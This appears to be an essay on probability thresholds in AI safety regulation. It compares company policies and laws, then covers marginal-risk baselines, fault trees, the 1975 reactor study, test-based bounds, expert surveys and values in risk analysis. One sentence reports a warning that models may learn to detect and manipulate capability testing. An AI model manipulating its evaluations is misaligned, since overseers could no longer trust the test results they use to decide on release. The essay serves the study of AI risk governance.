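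The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 went further than California's law by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" would have worked as a probability limit in words, with courts deciding what it meant. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's.

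Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. To approve a body, the attorney general had to be satisfied that its plan would reduce risk to an acceptable degree, but the bill did not define "acceptable" in numbers.

GovAI notes that company policies were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This helps explain why the laws share the policies' main omission.

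| Document | Severity cutoff | Acceptable probability | Tiers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Severe", no number | "Intolerable" above the threshold | Not required | Each company |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | In words | "Reliably low", as a goal for the industry | Four capability thresholds | The company, with its board's approval |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | High and critical capabilities | The company |
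| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | "Acceptable levels" | Three in each of three categories | Californian law for the cutoff, the company for the rest |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", undefined | Not stated | Critical capability levels | The company |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, for misuse | Not stated | Removed from the draft | The company |
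| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In words | "Acceptable" | Required, based on capabilities | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Optional | Legislators for the cutoff, the company for the tiers |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No "unreasonable risk" | None | Legislators, then courts |
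| California's SB 813, as introduced | None | "Acceptable" | None | Private bodies approved by the attorney general |

Only five of the ten documents define the disaster with a number, and those numbers range from more than 50 deaths to thousands. The common claim that AI rules specify the disaster but leave its probability vague therefore overstates how precisely they define the disaster.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

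The marginal risk of a model depends on whether the baseline is a world with only search engines or one that includes the models already on sale. To compare a model with search engines, researchers can give one group the model and another only the internet, then measure how well they carry out a dangerous task. Considering marginal risk is sensible to a point, because withholding a model protects nobody if it only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library.

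Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline that includes competitors' models can drift upwards. Suppose the yearly probability of a deadly cyberattack on hospitals is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and every company promises that its next model will add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the risk that existing models create. If ten releases each add the full amount, every company will have kept its promise, but the probability will have risen to 11 in 10,000, or about 1 in 900.

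*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a slippery slope and considers it especially dangerous for models that anyone can download. Releasing such a model raises the baseline permanently, because the company cannot recall the copies people have already made. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it, which lowers the baseline again.

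Company policies have allowed developers to consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a condition that becomes harder to meet as rival models improve.

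Anthropic's current policy still lets it consider marginal risk but requires it to be more open about doing so. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what benefits it expects. If marginal risk plays a major role in that justification, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules open increases in total risk to scrutiny but don't prevent them.

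Fixing the baseline in time would partly solve this problem. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. With a fixed baseline, each of the ten hospital models could add at most 1 in 10,000 to the original probability. The total would stay near 2 in 10,000 if all ten helped the same criminals in the same way, but it could still reach 11 in 10,000 if each helped a different group. Capping the total therefore also requires a risk budget that the companies share.

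### Proposals that go further

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes limits for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which most company policies leave out. A model crosses the limit for weapons if it is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack. The paper recommends a wide safety margin, such as stopping halfway to a human expert's ability, particularly for models that anyone can download. Some of its limits would apply regardless of a developer's safeguards, because users can often get around them.

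The recommendations also cover uncertain measurements. Suppose tests suggest that a model makes attackers 8% more successful, with a plausible range of 2% to 14%, and the limit is 10%. The model passes if the regulator uses the average but fails if it uses the top of the range. The Berkeley team would treat a range that includes the limit as a reason for larger tests.

Ideally, the team would add a stated risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood to each limit. One of its templates covers AI that speeds up AI research by y%, with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control, but the team leaves the values of y and z for others to set. Enforcement may be less of an obstacle, since almost 97% of experts in a survey the team cites thought it was technically feasible to halt a model's development or release at a threshold.

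The Future of Life Institute would require a numerical bound on the risk of major harm from any system strong in two of the three properties it considers. It put OpenAI's o3 in that group in February 2025, so under its scheme regulators would already have needed such a bound for models of that generation. A system strong in only one property would need a safety audit, and one strong in all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it.

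The institute cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for numerical bounds, claiming that American plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. The US limit for core damage is actually 1 in 10,000, and the institute's figure is closer to the limit for a large radioactive release. The mistake doesn't undermine the precedent, but it shows that anyone borrowing a number must carefully specify the event it applies to. Probability would also still matter in the top tier, where a proof is required. A proof covers only the system and conditions it describes, so someone would have to judge how likely the real world is to differ from them.

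### The case for capability limits, for now

One argument for keeping capability limits for now is that estimates of rare disasters are still so uncertain that a misleading number would be worse than an accurate description in words. Capability tests should be more consistent, since two laboratories that give the same model the same test should get similar scores. Regulators and companies can also use capability limits before anyone has agreed on an acceptable probability, which matters when companies release new models every few months.

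The main weakness of capability limits is that the public sees only a test score, not how much danger the developer has decided to accept. The limits can also be stricter than necessary. The Berkeley team accepts that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. The team still sets a conservative limit because it lacks reliable estimates of that chance.

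Capability tests are also becoming less dependable. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do, and it uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is more flexible than a pass mark, but two laboratories could easily disagree, so capability thresholds lose part of their advantage over risk estimates.

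Companies could keep capability limits as the binding rule and publish a rough probability range beside each one. OpenAI already estimates probabilities for three of its risk categories, so it would need to disclose those estimates. A range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year would be too wide to base a release decision on, but outsiders could ask why the company accepts a risk that could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

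## Estimating the probability of a disaster

The port town's inspector cannot check a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year by waiting for accidents, because a store at the limit would probably run for tens of thousands of years without one. The inspector has to rely instead on evidence such as failure rates for the store's parts, tests of its equipment or the judgement of experts. AI regulators would have to use the same kinds of evidence, all of which are weaker for AI.

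### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a delivery hose at the ammonia store breaks about once in ten years. The break kills 100 people only if three more things happen.

| Step | Probability | Frequency of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Hose breaks | 0.1 per year | 1 in 10 per year |
| Shut-off valve stays open | 0.002 | 1 in 5,000 |
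| Wind blows towards the houses | 0.25 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Alarm fails to get residents indoors in time | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |

A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes. The engineer uses one to estimate the valve's 0.002 probability of failure. The valve stays open if it sticks (0.001), if its control unit fails (0.0006), or if both gas detectors fail (0.02 each). The signal is lost only if both detectors fail, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities to get 0.0004. Any of the three causes is enough to keep the valve open, so the engineer adds their probabilities to get 0.002, ignoring the tiny chance that two occur together.

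The multiplication is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If a tenth of detector failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician miscalibrating them on the same afternoon, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023. The probability of the disaster then nearly doubles, to about 1 in 102,000, just within the town's limit. Buying the second detector from a different manufacturer might remove most of that shared risk, which the engineer probably would not have known to suggest without the tree.

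This tree covers only broken hoses. The engineer needs other trees for overfilling, earthquakes and ships that hit the jetty, and must add up the results. The total leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Most people call it WASH-1400, after its report number. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built trees for two American reactors. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most of these accidents would kill few people or none. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors would have a one in a million chance each year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of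 a meteorite killing that many.

The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it called the study's error bounds "greatly understated", and it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of that summary.

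Two months later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the cooling water. The study had ranked small leaks and human error as larger dangers than the big pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Its trees were therefore a good guide to the kind of accident to expect, regardless of how accurate its overall probability estimate was.

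Operating experience has since partly tested the total. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, three times the estimated rate, or one core in 4,000, five times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%. The study also did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one was about one in five.

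The figure was probably too low, but not absurdly so. Fukushima also showed a weakness in estimating risk reactor by reactor, because a single tsunami disabled three reactors. The record can be used to check only the frequency of core melts. Nobody will be able to check the one-in-a-million figure for 1,000 deaths against experience for a very long time.

### What clean tests can show

If equipment fails with probability p at each use, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

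p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. For the port town, 30 years without a disaster at one store shows only that the yearly probability is probably below 10%. The same record at a thousand identical stores would lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the town's limit.

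The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. An AI model that refuses 30,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests may still comply with the next one if a user has spent a week looking for wording that works. Because the user is searching for a failure, the trials are no longer a random sample of the requests the model will receive.

*Bounding the Black Box* uses a related method to certify AI systems. The regulator sets both the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. For a car's automatic braking system, ε might cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The developer takes an image that the system classifies correctly, disturbs it at random many times, and records the system's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer each time. The developer then fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate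 the probability that a disturbance would cause an error, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a safety margin.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It holds that the true average exceeds the average over n sampled images by t or more with a probability of at most

e^(−2nt²)

Hoeffding's inequality makes fewer assumptions than the 3/n rule but needs far more data. For a margin of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 150 million images instead of 30,000. The proposal uses aviation's limit of one in a billion for its braking example, and it mentions 99% confidence. At those values, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. The proposal describes the inequality as very conservative but doesn't include this calculation, and the braking example contains no measured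 results.

The example also sets its limit per hour of driving but measures errors per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in a billion images could mean one error every 28,000 hours. A misread image may not cause a crash, but checking the limit still requires converting errors per image into crashes per hour.

The certificate assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, that the sampled images represent real driving, that conditions stay within ε and that nobody is attacking the system. When researchers tested language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often failed a test for normality, even after a correction. The estimates were still close to the true values, at 94.44% against 94.61% in one case. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The method seems better suited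 to finding moderately unreliable systems than to certifying extremely reliable ones.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Where testing cannot reach, analysts rely on arguments from theory, and an argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for rare disasters. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

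P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster X if its argument A is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then about 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³), or roughly one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

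An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Physicists have made large errors too. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

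The safety case for the Brookhaven collider also had a gap. The physicists inferred from the survival of the Earth and Moon that natural particle collisions are harmless, but nobody would have been around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out and fixed the argument. The safety case also included a bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years, which took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the physicists were trying to measure.

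An estimate of 30% could just as well be too high as too low. But if an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not rule out every action, even though no argument is ever certain. Their example is dropping a pencil, which they say has no plausible way of destroying the world and seems just as likely to do so as not dropping it.

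The practical remedy is to use several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example, adding a second argument lowers the total probability of disaster from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, took this approach. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably carry an electric charge and so would already be evident in nature, and that any dangerous ones would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. However, these arguments rely on some of the same physics, so their flaws may not be fully independent.

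The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A), because nobody knows how to estimate it. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, setting it to 10% gives a total probability of 1 in 10,000, while setting it to one in a million gives two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is fragile than for replacing it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the black hole analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small hardly matters, because any realistic chance of error is far larger.

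This limits which thresholds a community can enforce. In the port town, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster if it is, adds 1 in 1 million to the estimate. That is a tenth of the town's limit, which is tolerable. But the same addition would be a billion times larger than a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for human extinction.

### Risk models for AI

Fault trees work for an ammonia store because engineers can list its parts and look up how often each one fails. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this method is hard to apply to AI because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and developers keep changing it. It may also fail in ways that no designer anticipated. They compare assessing such a network to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself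 while running.

The method starts from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and asks assessors to trace how each could lead to harm in society. The assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but their width makes a threshold harder to apply. If an assessor multiplies three factors, each known only to within a factor of ten, the result can span a factor of 1,000. If the limit falls near the middle of that span, the estimate can't show whether the system is above or below it.

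Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for finer estimates by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate these quantities without AI, from crime statistics and past cases. Experts then judge how each would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular test task. This is a fuller version of the hospital calculation, with ranges instead of single numbers. To see whether reviewers would notice bad inputs, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

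The success rate depends on a chain of steps, and the chance of passing each one is estimated assuming the previous one worked. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time, and one with a 95% chance succeeds 60% of the time.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, then discussed the results and revised them. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them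 to produce a spread of possible totals. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 raised the estimated damage. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and some of the two groups' estimates of added risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

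Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that critics can point to the estimate they dispute, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "significant risk". The method also depends on a set of test tasks that current models cannot fully solve, so analysts have to extend the method as models improve.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

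For broader dangers, researchers mostly ask experts for the final probability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

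| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, current practice | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practice. Even with safeguards, none of the 24 fell below 5%. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, or 1 in 21.

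These figures probably overstate the danger of mass death. The financial cutoff is low for some risks. If cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. The participants specialised in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The form may also have inflated small probabilities, since people dividing 100 points among five boxes are unlikely to give one box a hundredth of a point. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

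Estimates of the probability of extinction vary at least as much. Saeri and colleagues cite roughly 3% this century, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That was the median among AI specialists, while the median among superforecasters was 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and ended up almost as far apart as they began. Tokson (2024) writes in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave a probability that high, depending on how the question described the outcome, and the median was usually 5%.

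| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Aaronson | About 2% | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in extinction |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe loss of control |
| Tegmark | 90% | Existential threat from highly advanced AI |

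The estimates differ partly because they cover different events and periods, but mostly because the people making them disagree. Tokson argues that such estimates are more than guesses. He divides extinction into stages (someone builds AI far more capable than people, it pursues the wrong goals, and humanity dies out as a result) and finds precedents for each, such as the species that humans have driven to extinction. This is an event tree, and multiplying its probabilities magnifies disagreement. Someone who gives the stages 50%, 20% and 10% arrives at 1%, while someone who gives them 90%, 50% and 50% arrives at 22.5%.

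Even so, estimates that differ widely can sometimes be compared with a limit. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the probability at which the port town closes an ammonia store. Even a community that trusts the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, would have to explain why it accepts a higher probability of extinction than of 100 deaths. Only people who put the risk thousands of times lower, as some researchers do, can avoid having to explain this.

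### Limits that nobody can verify

Critics can object that a limit is useless if nobody can show whether an activity meets it. No test could show that an activity's risk of causing extinction is below one in 100 million a year, and a single argument for safety could show this only if the chance of an error in the argument were extremely small.

One reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If honest estimates of an ammonia store's risk fall on both sides of the town's limit, the store stays closed when the operator has to prove it is safe, and opens when the town has to prove it is dangerous. The limit therefore affects the outcome even though nobody can verify the risk. But no developer could currently prove that the risk of extinction is below one in 100 million, so for extinction the rule would amount to a ban. A community may want a ban, but it should decide that openly rather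 than discover afterwards that its probability limit imposed one.

Tokson would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require a precise probability. But he applies this rule only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, so someone still has to set a rough probability threshold for what counts as trivial.

A less drastic option is to compare the limit with the top of the estimated range instead of the best estimate. This rewards operators for gathering better evidence, since a narrower range can bring them under the limit without any change to the tank. It also shuts some safe stores. The number depends on whether the town requires 95% or 99% confidence, which is partly a value judgement. The main difficulty is that analysts also produce the range, and they can make it too narrow, which was the Lewis group's criticism of WASH-1400. A regulator would therefore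 be wise to widen the range or commission a second analysis from a rival team.

The most workable approach for AI is to use the limit to set proxies that inspectors can check, as Koessler and colleagues prefer. American nuclear regulators similarly judge reactors largely by the estimated frequency of core damage, because estimating deaths would add uncertain assumptions about weather and evacuation. Since 1979, following the Lewis group's advice, they have also studied minor faults that could have led to core damage. These faults happen often enough to show whether the trees used to estimate core damage frequency are roughly right.

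Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that an estimate of a rare disaster should also predict how often smaller ones occur, so that it can be checked. Murray and colleagues note that, for AI, a predicted tenfold rise in damage is easy to compare with what happens. In the hospital example, analysts expected a model with a test score of 40% to double the share of criminal groups that get into a network. If break-ins rise tenfold instead, the regulator can lower the capability threshold before a break-in kills 100 people.

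## Value judgements in risk analysis, and how to contest them

Suppose a competent analyst estimates the risk from the port town's ammonia store at just under the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. A resident might find no error in the arithmetic and still have good grounds to object. The analyst had to decide how much evidence was enough, what to assume where there was none, and whose deaths to count, and different decisions could have kept the store closed.

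### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it forces scientists to make value judgements as part of their work:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
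4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

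The fourth premise can be put into numbers. Let q be the probability that the store breaches the town's limit. Opening an unsafe store does harm A, and closing a safe one does harm B. Opening it does less expected harm if qA is smaller than (1 − q)B, which means

q < B/(A + B)

If opening an unsafe store is 19 times as bad as closing a safe one, the inspector should open a store only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability must be below 1%. An inspector who demands 95% certainty that a store is safe out of habit is therefore acting as if opening an unsafe store were 19 times as bad as closing a safe one, perhaps without having thought about it.

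In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to the choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion, when they select methods and classify data. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose and less likely to permit a dangerous one. An official who sees only the final count can't tell how the pathologists classified the borderline slides.

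### Should scientists report only probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected Rudner's first premise in 1956. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same evidence could justify giving the vaccine to animals but not to children, so no single standard of acceptance suits both uses. Jeffrey's approach fits a probability threshold well, since the analyst can report a probability of 1 in 150,000 and let the town compare it with its limit.

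Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 150,000 has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Jeffrey could answer that a probability expresses the scientist's degree of confidence and is not another hypothesis to accept or reject. That is a reasonable answer to Rudner, but it does not deal with Douglas's slides, because the analyst must classify the data before calculating anything from them. In principle the analyst could assign a probability to every doubtful item and carry them all through the calculation, but a large fault tree has too many such items for anyone to do this completely.

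Putting an estimate into words can also require a value judgement. Katie Steele, a philosopher of science, pointed out in 2012 that scientists who advise governments often have to translate their beliefs into a coarse official scale, with labels such as "likely" and "very likely". When a belief falls between two labels, they have to round it up or down, and the better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

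Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge until their claims are beyond reasonable doubt. An analyst who isn't sure of 1 in 150,000 can say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million". But with a range that wide, the inspector would have to make the judgement the analyst avoided. Jeffrey's advice is still good practice, because a probability gives the town more information than a verdict of "safe". Following it means the analyst makes fewer value judgements, but still some.

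### Where values enter an estimate

| Choice | How it could affect the ammonia store |
|---|---|
| Which harms count | A release that kills 60 people and blinds 200 is not a disaster if the town counts only deaths |
| Whose deaths count | Leaving out 12 of the store's own workers turns 105 deaths into 93, below the cutoff of 100 |
| Which scenarios to include | Leaving out sabotage treats its probability as zero |
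| Default assumptions | A new valve has no record, so the analyst must assume a failure rate |
| Which experts to ask | Chemical engineers and firefighters may have seen different kinds of accident |
| How to pool disagreements | An average gives more influence to the highest estimate than a median does |
| Best estimate or upper bound | The best estimate may meet the limit when the upper bound does not |

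How experts' estimates are pooled can decide the result, even though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of disaster at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Their median is 1 in 100,000, exactly at the town's limit. Their average is about 1 in 3,000, more than 30 times higher, because nearly all of it comes from the most worried expert's estimate. Averaging makes sense if each expert has an equal chance of being right, whereas a town that suspects one of them is badly mistaken has reason to use the median.

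Some value judgements come before the analysis begins. Ziosi and colleagues explain that planning a risk assessment determines which effects it emphasises and which affected groups the developer consults. They find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse an AI system.

### Two honest analysts

Two engineers receive the same file on the ammonia store. A delivery hose breaks about once in ten years, and the wind blows towards the houses a quarter of the time. In 1,000 tests, the shut-off valve stayed open twice and closed late once. Residents failed to get indoors in time in two of 20 drills, all held in daylight, although half of all deliveries arrive at night.

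| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The late closure | Not a failure, so the valve fails 0.2% of the time | A failure, so the valve fails 0.3% of the time |
| Night deliveries | The alarm works as well as by day, so it fails 10% of the time | The alarm fails twice as often at night, so it fails 15% of the time overall |
| Probability of disaster per year | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 89,000 |
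| Result | The store may open, with conditions | The store stays closed |

Each engineer can defend both of their choices. The first thinks a valve that closes late still holds back most of the ammonia, and more people are already indoors at night. The second thinks a few extra seconds could release a lethal amount, and sleeping residents may not hear the alarm. If the second engineer had made only one of those choices, the estimate would have been about 1 in 133,000 and the store could have opened. The first engineer could also have kept the store closed by using the 95% upper bound on the valve's failure rate, about 0.63%, instead of the observed rate, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 63,500.

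A night drill would settle part of the disagreement. Until the town holds one, somebody has to choose an assumption, and they may reasonably consider whether opening a dangerous store would be worse than closing a safe one.

A similar disagreement has arisen over AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of Anthropic's report and other confidential data to review the company's assessment of the danger that AI could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations could therefore agree that the risk was low and still disagree about whether a safeguard tied to the threshold should apply.

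Reviewers can also accept that a conclusion may be true while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. They were disputing how much evidence was enough, which is the decision in Rudner's third premise.

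### Can analysis be kept apart from policy?

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. The committee told agencies to distinguish between risk assessment, which means estimating the danger, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. The aim was to stop officials from adjusting an estimate to suit a decision they had already made.

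The Red Book took a more moderate position than the strict separation it is often cited to support. The committee rejected moving assessment into a separate organisation. It also identified about 50 points at which an assessor might have to choose between scientifically plausible options, such as whether to count benign tumours. It recommended that agencies write down their default choices in advance. This would stop an assessor from counting benign tumours for one chemical and ignoring them for another to get the desired answer, and it would give critics a written rule to dispute.

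The Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the public should be involved much earlier. If residents near a factory worry about asthma and the analysts study only cancer deaths, even excellent analysis won't address the residents' concern. The report therefore recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Affected people help frame the question, analysts work on it, and both discuss the results and decide what needs more study. This takes longer, and well-organised groups that can send people to every meeting may dominate the process.

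Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who worked on environmental risk, wanted to make the ethical choices explicit. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991) she argued that when the evidence is uncertain, regulators should prefer mistakes that protect the public to mistakes that protect the producer, because the public often has less information, receives less of the benefit and has not consented to the danger. She proposed that several groups prepare rival analyses with different ethical weights. She also proposed giving more influence to experts whose earlier predictions had proved accurate, though this is hard to apply to disasters that have never happened.

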